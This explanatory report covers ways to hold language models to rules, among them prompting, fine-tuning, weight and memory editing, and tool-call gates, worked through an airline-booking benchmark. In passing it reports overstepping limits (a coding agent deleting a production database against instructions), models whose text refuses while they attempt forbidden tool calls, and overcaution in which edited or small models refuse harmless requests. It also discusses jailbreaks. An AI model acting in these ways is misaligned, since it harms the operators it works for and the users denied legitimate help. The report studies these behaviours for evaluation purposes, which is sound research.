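# Model editing and tool use as ways to hold language models to rules

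## What does it mean to hold a language model to a rule?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text a fragment at a time. Businesses connect these models to booking systems, patient records and payment software, and they need the models to follow rules, such as a refund limit or a ban on changing certain fares. A rule here is a stated condition that the model's text or actions must satisfy. Developers can hold a model to a rule by training it further, by editing it, or by routing its actions through software that checks them. Model editing is a targeted change to a few of the model's weights, to an added memory or to the context, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Knowing roughly where a model's answers come from helps explain why these approaches fail in different ways.

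### How a model arrives at an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two things determine those probabilities. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is whatever text the model receives at that moment: the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, any data that software has pasted in. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product over its m tokens,

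$$\pi(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}; \theta),$$

where θ stands for the weights and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens already produced. So anyone who wants a different result has to change x, change θ, or step in after y has come out.

Pre-training sets a model's weights by having it predict the next token across a large amount of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. After this stage, the model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continues with calendar trivia and fragments of web pages. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, turns such a model into an assistant.

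Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers, and raises the probability of each token in the good answer. An airline might use transcripts in which an agent politely declines to change a cheap ticket. In preference training, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt x and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards one specific answer, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and also shows the model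 which kinds to avoid, which matters for prohibitions.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model, and the trick is algebraic. Let π₀ be the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The best model for a given reward is then, in the formula that Zeng and colleagues present, proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turn this around and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, which cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So developers can put the log-ratio in the reward's place and train the language model on the pairs directly, by minimising

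$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

For the airline, $y_w$ would be a refusal and $y_l$ an answer that agrees to the change.

Training on demonstrations or preference pairs can alter every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. Beside a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. It can use the same training data.

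### The airline assistant

Most of what follows uses one example, the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. One language model plays the service agent and another plays the customer. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and its arguments for outside software to execute. It also receives a policy, a written document that lists the rules for this deployment. Two of those rules matter here: basic-economy flights cannot be modified, and before any action that updates the booking database, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes" from the customer. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor benchmark, keeps the confirmation rule in nearly the same words.

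Suppose a customer holds a basic-economy ticket for Monday and wants to fly on Tuesday. The agent should decline, but it may offer what the policy does permit, such as cancelling and rebooking if the customer bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago. The booking software would accept the change, however, and the policy includes a warning about this: "The API does not check these for the agent".

The rule is also less simple than it looks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares the ban on changing basic economy flights with another clause of the same policy, which lets every reservation, basic economy included, change cabin as long as the flights stay the same. Read literally, the policy lets a passenger pay to move up to economy and then change flights, because no clause forbids it. Anyone turning the rule into training data, an edit or a line of code must first decide what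 it means.

A program can read the fare class from a database record, but a customer's confirmation exists only in the conversation. In a sample dialogue from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), a customer asks to cancel a flight, gives an ID and a reason, and agrees only after the assistant asks for a "yes" to that particular cancellation. An earlier "yes" to something else would not count. For this reason, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *PolicyGuard* that following a policy depends more on the dialogue than on the value of any one argument in a tool call.

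### Four places for the rule

A developer can write the ban on changing basic-economy flights into the prompt, fine-tune it into the weights, edit it into the weights or an added memory, or build it into the software around the tools.

The easiest way to hold a model to a rule is to put the rule in the prompt, and the standard τ-bench agent relies on this. When Yao and colleagues took the policy out of the prompt, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 50 airline tasks fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent, presumably because it had made little use of the policy. Both models are old now, but the contrast shows that a prompt's effect depends on the model reading it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when rules appear only in a prompt. One of its examples is a coding agent that deleted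 a production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes.

Fine-tuning puts the rule, or a general habit of applying such rules, into the model's weights. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,958 recorded task runs from ten service domains. On 70 airline tasks, the share that the model completed in all three attempts rose from 4.3 to 27.1 per cent. Despite this large gain, the model still failed nearly three in four tasks at least once. The score covers the whole task, so it reflects both how well the model follows rules and how well it finds flights and fills in tool-call arguments.

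Editing also works inside the model, but makes a much smaller change. An editing method takes one prompt, such as "Can I move my basic-economy flight to Tuesday?", and the answer the model should give. Some methods then change a few weight matrices, while others store the correction in a memory that is used when a similar request arrives. Researchers developed many of these methods to correct facts, such as the name of an officeholder. Enforcing a prohibition is more demanding, because it has to hold for every request it covers, however the customer words it.

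Software around the tools does not change the model. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, attaches the basic-economy sentence to the tool `update_reservation_flights` as a condition named `cabin_is_basic_economy`. Such a check is a gate, which sits between the model and the tool and can refuse the call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database that returns either allow or reject, and their gates contain no language model.

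### Making a breach unlikely and preventing it

Prompts, fine-tuning and most edits work by shifting the probabilities in the formula above, and they can shift them a long way. But the standard output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the forbidden tool call still has some chance of appearing. Setting the sampler to take the most likely token every time removes the randomness, but some unforeseen wording may make the forbidden call the most likely one. Even if only one request in a thousand ended in a breach, an airline that handled 10,000 such requests a day would wrongly change about ten tickets daily.

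A gate acts on the call after the model has produced it. If the condition is right and every route to the database runs through the gate, the booking stays unchanged, whatever probability the model gave the call. Baracaldo separates soft enforcement, which is stochastic and carries no guarantee, from hard enforcement, which is deterministic. She says that fine-tuning, alignment training and unlearning (training that removes an unwanted behaviour) can shrink a model's security gap, but that no method so far closes it. She advises using hard enforcement wherever a rule is concrete enough, but many rules are not. For example, no program can decide with certainty whether a reply is sycophantic, and for a rule like that she accepts soft enforcement as the best available option.

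The difference matters most when a breach produces no error message. Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, five times each. In 78 per cent of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures may not be rule breaches, since picking the wrong flight would look the same, but an operator who relied on error messages would have missed them all.

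Prevention also has limits. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to let a call through if the gate's own code crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate work but weakens the guarantee. A gate also doesn't necessarily teach the model to follow the rule. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and detected no drop in attempted forbidden tool calls when enforcement software blocked them.

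### Words and actions

An assistant can correctly tell a customer that basic-economy tickets do not allow changes and still send the tool call that changes one. It can also promise a change that never happens, and a gate on the booking tool would not prevent that promise. So rules about text and rules about actions need separate tests.

The gap between a model's text and its tool calls is well documented for harmful requests. Cartagena and Teixeira collected 17,420 test runs in fields such as pharmacy, finance and law, and found cases in all six models where the final text refused a request although the model had already attempted the forbidden call. There were still 219 such cases in the runs where the system prompt told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool.

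Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, 384 harmful requests each, once as plain chat and again with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool setting. Part of this gap may come from phrasing, because the prompts in the tool setting named specific tools. Both studies also concern plainly harmful requests. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that an ordinary commercial rule about fares would show the same gap.

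Training on refusals in text sometimes carries over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which three combinations of model and training recipe reduced harmful tool calls and left the tested harmless behaviour intact. With the same recipe, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests as well.

### What to ask of a method

Any method should at least handle the case its designers had in mind. For an edit, edit success measures how often the edited model gives the intended answer to the exact prompt used to make the edit. Customers will rarely use that prompt. For example, "Could I fly home a day later?" falls under the airline's rule but contains neither "basic economy" nor "modify". Generalisation measures how often an edit holds on such rewordings and on related cases.

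Models also often have to follow several rules at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve simultaneous constraints, all of which a program could verify. At eight constraints, a model that met each one about 41 per cent of the time met all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases. If the failures were independent, that figure would be below 0.1 per cent, so the failures evidently cluster. Even the strongest model fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints. The airline policy contains well over a dozen rules, although only a few apply to any one request.

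The benchmark by Singh and colleagues also tests models under pressure, with simulated customers who are anxious, annoyed or argumentative and can walk out. An airline wants the rule to hold every time, so average success is a poor guide. To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. With n attempts and c successes, they estimate it as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ and average over tasks. GLM-5.3, the best model in one of the two settings that Singh and colleagues used, averaged 78.6 per cent over three attempts but completed only 66.5 per cent of tasks on all three. When a different language model played the customer, the second figure dropped to 31.7 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of that drop came from tougher customers and how much from a clumsier simulation.

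Finally, a method should also be judged by how much legitimate behaviour it prevents, because an assistant that refuses everything never breaks the rule. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, but it also called a tool on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, against 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. A violation rate (the share of executed state-changing tool calls that break the policy) therefore means little without task success (the share of tasks completed correctly). For edits, the equivalent measure is locality, the extent to which unrelated behaviour stays unchanged. Gates need a similar check. The τ-bench airline has no separate tool for cabin changes, so they go through `update_reservation_flights`. A gate that rejected every call to that tool on a basic-economy booking would stop all the forbidden flight changes, but it would also block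 cabin upgrades.

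## How does model editing change what a model says?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds to that vector. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The best-known methods for editing weights change only the feed-forward part, on the theory that it works as a memory.

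### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, a feed-forward layer takes the vector h at one position and computes

$$k = \sigma(Uh), \qquad m = Wk.$$

U and W are weight matrices, and σ here is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then adds m to h. Multiplying by U compares h with every row of U, and the entries of k measure how strongly each row matches. Multiplying by W adds up the columns of W, weighted by those matches. So one can read each row of U as a key that detects some pattern in the text, and the corresponding column of W as the value the layer retrieves when that pattern appears.

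In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this reading on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in a time range, and another to text about television shows.

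The evidence for the values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next word of its key's best-matching text in at most about 3.5 per cent of cases, though this is far above chance. A single entry also rarely determines the output. A typical input activated hundreds of entries per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. We therefore shouldn't expect a single row to hold the fare rule. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as only one interpretation of the layer, which seems about right.

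### Rewriting one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole vector k as the key and W as a table that returns a value v when multiplied by k. The paper's method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in a single layer so that one key returns a new value.

The researchers first had to choose which layer to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer (Seattle) less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its original value, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6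 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Around that position the feed-forward output accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

Before changing any weights, Meng and colleagues compute a key k\* and a value v\*. To get k\*, they run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random prefixes and average the k vectors at the name's last token. To get v\*, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's normal output at that position. A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit can change the Space Needle's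 location to Paris without changing what kind of thing the model describes it as.

The remaining problem is to make W send k\* to v\* while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored and the columns of V their values, and write $C = KK^\top$, where ⊤ swaps rows and columns. ROME assumes that W is the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that $WC = VK^\top$. It looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises $\|W'K - V\|^2$ subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives

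$$W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C (which is symmetric) leaves $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The requirement $W'k_* = v_*$ then determines Λ, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that the new output exactly matches the wanted one. C describes which directions the old keys tend to occupy, and its inverse makes the update smaller along the most common of those directions. Nobody can list the keys that a model stored in pre-training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys produced by a sample of Wikipedia text.

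The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, so all its rows are multiples of that row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this pattern can reveal which layers someone has edited.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

$$(W' - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The edit shifts the output for every key in the same direction, scaled by how much the key overlaps with k\*. An edit can therefore hold on rewordings, whose keys lie close to k\*. Edits also affect different questions whose keys lie just as close, because the formula doesn't distinguish them from rewordings.

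### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys and values have only two entries, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key simply returns itself. Let k\* = (1, 0) be the key for "basic economy", and let the edit ask for the value v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

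The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it is at right angles to k\*. The key for ordinary "economy", a fare with a similar name and different rules, might be (0.8, 0.6). It returned (0.8, 0.6) before the edit and now returns (0, 1.4). Its overlap with k\* is 0.8, so its output changes by 80 per cent as much as the output for k\*.

A more basic problem for the airline is that a customer's question may not trigger the edit. ROME stores each fact as a subject, relation and object, and it takes the key from the end of the subject's name. "Could I fly home a day later?" doesn't mention the subject, "basic economy". Those words may appear later in the booking record that the software returns, but ROME's tests used ordinary factual sentences, so they don't show whether a database field would trigger the edit. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits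 moral judgements, instead takes the key from the last token of a phrase that describes an action.

ROME edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### Many edits at once

ROME's formula inserts one association at a time, which is too few for a whole policy. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extend it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. They put the new keys in the columns of a matrix K₁ and the new values in V₁, so that the gaps form the matrix $R = V_1 - WK_1$. MEMIT then minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together, and the change to W is

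$$\Delta = RK_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is an average over keys from sample text, and λ sets the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones (15,000 is a typical value). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two methods: ROME stores the new pair exactly, whereas MEMIT stores it approximately. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for "basic economy" halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

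MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Then it edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. It recomputes the keys each time because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

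After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7 per cent of the edited prompts and 89.7 per cent of rewordings. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it scored 21.0 and 19.6 per cent, below the unedited model's 26.4 and 25.8 per cent. MEMIT works less well when edits are made one at a time, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that such edits increasingly affected neighbouring facts.

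### Protecting other keys

MEMIT balances errors on old associations against errors on new ones, so it can alter some old associations to fit the new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for an update Δ with ΔK₀ = 0. Such an update gives (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer returns the same output as before for every protected key.

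To get such an update, they compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are the directions in which the protected keys vary. They keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are practically zero, since the protected keys have almost no component along them, and use these as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$. Multiplying an update by $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ then removes any part that would act on the protected keys. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it.

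In the two-dimensional example, suppose the airline wants to protect the key for ordinary economy, (0.8, 0.6). The update must still turn the output for (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it must now do nothing to (0.8, 0.6). The row vector in the update therefore has to be at right angles to (0.8, 0.6) and still give 1 when multiplied by (1, 0). The vector (1, −4/3) meets both conditions, so the smallest update that works is

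$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{4}{3} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & \tfrac{4}{3} \\ 1 & -\tfrac{4}{3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now (1, 0) returns (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) returns itself, but the output for (0, 1), which ROME's update left alone, moves from (0, 1) to (4/3, −1/3). The update is also 5/3 as large as ROME's, and this ratio grows without limit as the protected key gets closer to the edited one. In two dimensions, no other update satisfies both conditions. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so many more updates are possible, but an update that avoids the protected directions must still act along others, and it will change the output for any unprotected key that lies along them.

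The example simplifies AlphaEdit in a few ways. Real eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. They also penalise large updates, and with P in place they solve

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2,$$

where the columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits, so that a new edit doesn't undo an old one. With no earlier edits and the numbers above, the penalty is strong enough that the output for "basic economy" would move only about 26 per cent of the way to its target. For longer key vectors the penalty matters less.

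Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 94.2 per cent of rewordings, compared with 65.7 and 64.7 per cent for MEMIT. On prompts about neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, the score fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9 after AlphaEdit and 51.6 after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the keys in K₀, but the neighbouring facts were presumably in the position of (0, 1) in the example.

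### Editing without changing the weights

Another way to edit a model is to wrap software around it and leave W as it was. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, do this with a system called SERAC, which has a list of stored edits, a scope classifier and a second language model. A stored edit z might be the question "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". When a new input x arrives, the classifier g estimates the probability that x falls under each stored edit. Let z\* be the edit with the highest estimate. SERAC then returns

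$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5, \end{cases}$$

where f is the original model and h is the second one, which receives the stored edit together with the input. The developers train g on pairs of edits and inputs, some related and some not, and train h to answer as if the edit were true.

With this design, the order of the edits does not matter, because each is a separate entry in a list, and the system does not need access to the original model's weights. An edit can also be an instruction instead of a question with its answer, which brings it closer to a rule than a fact about a prime minister is. Mitchell and colleagues gave a small chatbot the entry "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", after which it said that it disliked bananas.

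The classifier is the weak point. Mitchell and colleagues built a harder question-answering test in which some inputs fall under an edit only by inference and others resemble an edit but lie outside it. The classifier recognised 98.5 per cent of the easy inputs that fell under an edit but only 85.5 per cent of the hard ones, while the second model answered 98.7 per cent of those hard inputs correctly. In a fact-checking test, the classifier was right on only 70.6 per cent of the inputs that resembled an edit but lay outside it. The airline would meet the first kind of input when a customer asks to fly home a day later, and the second when a customer asks for a cabin upgrade.

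When the classifier finds a match, the reply comes from the second model, which in the question-answering tests was much smaller than the original. An airline would need that model to carry on a sensible conversation with the customer.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which retrieves the right edit and shows it to the original model. They used the same classifier and T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. On the basic questions, success on inputs that an edit covered fell from 98.6 to 48.7 per cent, so the model often failed to use the edit it was shown.

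In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) put the new fact in the prompt along with 32 worked examples, a method they call in-context knowledge editing (IKE). It works better with larger models. Each example contains a different new fact, a question and the right reply. In "copy" examples, the question matches the new fact directly and the reply repeats it. In "update" examples, the question is reworded. In "retain" examples, the question is about something unrelated, so the old answer should stand. One retain example pairs the new fact "Messi plays tennis" with a question about who produced Google, and the reply is "Larry Page". Software picks the examples whose facts are most similar to the one being edited and places the most similar last, closest to the question.

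In-context editing is much like writing the policy into the system prompt, as the standard τ-bench agent does, but it adds examples that show the model where a rule applies and where it stops applying. The edit lasts only as long as the software keeps supplying the text, which takes up room in every request. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tries to replace the long prefix with a much shorter one that has the same effect. The choice of examples could also improve. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that existing systems choose examples only by similarity of wording and meaning, not by whether they help. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues that developers should stop editing weights to update knowledge and supply the new information as context instead.

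### How to measure an edit

Let x_e be the prompt that a developer edits and y_e the answer it should now get. Write f for the original model and f′ for the edited one. Let I be the set of other prompts that the edit ought to affect, each with its correct new answer y_x, and O the set of prompts that it ought not to affect. Then, averaging over edits,

$$\text{edit success} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f'(x_e) = y_e\}\big],$$

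$$\text{generalisation} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in I}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f'(x) = y_x\}\big],$$

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in O}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f'(x) = f(x)\}\big],$$

where **1** counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the airline, x_e might be "Can I move my basic-economy flight to Tuesday?", I would contain "Could I fly home a day later?" from a customer with such a ticket, and O would contain questions about baggage, other fares and cabin upgrades.

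Papers define these terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues define "edit success" as an average over all the prompts that an edit should affect, so it includes what this report calls generalisation. They also report the complement of locality, which they call drawdown. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a demanding standard for generalisation, which covers both rewordings and questions whose answers follow logically from the edited fact.

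Many of the published figures also rest on a weaker test than these formulas suggest. To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model that gave the new answer 2 per cent, the old answer 1 per cent and some third answer 60 per cent would pass, although it would usually say the third answer. Unedited GPT-J already passes on about 16 per cent of the statements by this measure.

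The locality score on CounterFact reverses the comparison, using subjects for which the old answer is true and should still rank above the new one. For example, one edit changes the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and it should leave other physicists' field as physics. These prompts are a stricter test than those in zsRE, an older question-answering set that pairs each edit with a random unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues found that the zsRE score barely detects damage, because edits mostly affect related subjects. The zsRE score also measures how often the model is right, not whether its answer has changed. MEMIT scored only 26.6 per cent on it after 10,000 edits, but the unedited model scored 27.0.

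Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact records, all by the probability test:

| Method | Edit success (%) | Generalisation (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact in the prompt, no examples | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, 32 examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |

The methods differ little in edit success. A prompt containing only the new fact does poorly on locality, because the model tends to give the new answer to questions about other subjects too. Adding worked examples corrects most of this, and on OPT-175B, a much larger model, it raises locality from 32.3 to 85.1 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also claim a 30-point advantage for IKE over ROME on locality, but that figure compares the average gap in probability between the old and new answers, which was 35.2 points for IKE and 5.0 for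 ROME. ROME did slightly better on how often the old answer remained more probable than the new one.

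## How are edits used to impose rules of conduct?

ROME needs a named subject, such as the Space Needle, which a rule of conduct lacks. A rule applies to an open-ended set of requests that may have no words in common. A ban on helping with theft, for example, covers both a question about selling a stolen painting and one about a neighbour's unlocked car. Editing a rule into a model therefore requires other ways to choose which weights to change and to make the edit affect only forbidden requests.

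Most of the work so far concerns safety rules, which require a model to refuse harmful requests even when the user tries a jailbreak (text designed to get round the model's safety training). None of the experiments below tested a commercial rule such as the ban on changing basic-economy flights, so the airline has to apply their results with some care.

### Editing from a single example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, left ROME and MEMIT out of their experiments because both need an explicit subject. Their own method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), starts from one harmful request X inside a jailbreak, together with an unsafe answer and a safe one. They run both answers through the model, compare the resulting vectors after every layer, and pick the layer where the two differ most:

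$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \| h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \|.$$

In that layer they free only W, the second feed-forward matrix, and freeze the rest of the model. A few steps of gradient descent then reduce

$$-c\,\log P_{\text{new}}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\big).$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely. In the second, q is an ordinary question, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the edited model's predictions for q differ from those before the edit. The constant c balances the two terms. S is a fixed instruction to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable, and it is added to the end of every user's request. For the airline, X could be a customer's plea to move a basic-economy flight, and the safe answer would be a polite refusal.

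This procedure doesn't define the class of requests that X belongs to, so the refusal has to spread by resemblance, as it does with ROME, but from a whole passage instead of a name. To measure how far it spreads, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit from 48 jailbreaks and 540 harmful questions in nine categories. After each edit, they tested the model on the same question without its jailbreak, the same question with a different jailbreak, other questions with the same jailbreak, and other questions with different jailbreaks. Averaged over these four tests, the share of safe answers rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent on Mistral 7B, both open-weight models from 2023.

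The added instruction deserves a good part of the credit. Wang and colleagues also tested it without the edit, and the edit without it. The percentages of safe answers were:

| | Llama 2: edited prompt | Llama 2: new question and jailbreak | Mistral: edited prompt | Mistral: new question and jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 | 21.2 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| Instruction only | 62.7 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 74.8 |
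| Edit only | 97.8 | 52.2 | 99.1 | 60.6 |
| Both | 96.0 | 77.5 | 95.4 | 93.6 |

DINM's edit did far better than prompting on the request it was made from. On unfamiliar requests, a sentence or two of prompting did slightly better than the edit on Llama 2 and much better on Mistral. Using both worked better than either alone, so the edit contributes something that prompting doesn't, but DINM's headline figures are for the two combined.

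Choosing the right layer also helped. Editing a randomly chosen layer instead lowered the average over all five tests from 96.6 to 67.9 per cent on Mistral and from 88.6 to 80.3 per cent on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that DINM partly erases a "toxic region" of the model. The direct evidence for erasure is thin. Toxicity in the edited weights, as measured by a classifier they trained, fell by only 2.72 per cent, and they call the mechanism hypothetical.

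### Refusing too much

After a DINM edit, a model asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court might apologise and decline to give an opinion. Wang and colleagues report this themselves, and also that edited models tend to repeat sentences, but they describe the overall damage as relatively minor. Mistral's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent.

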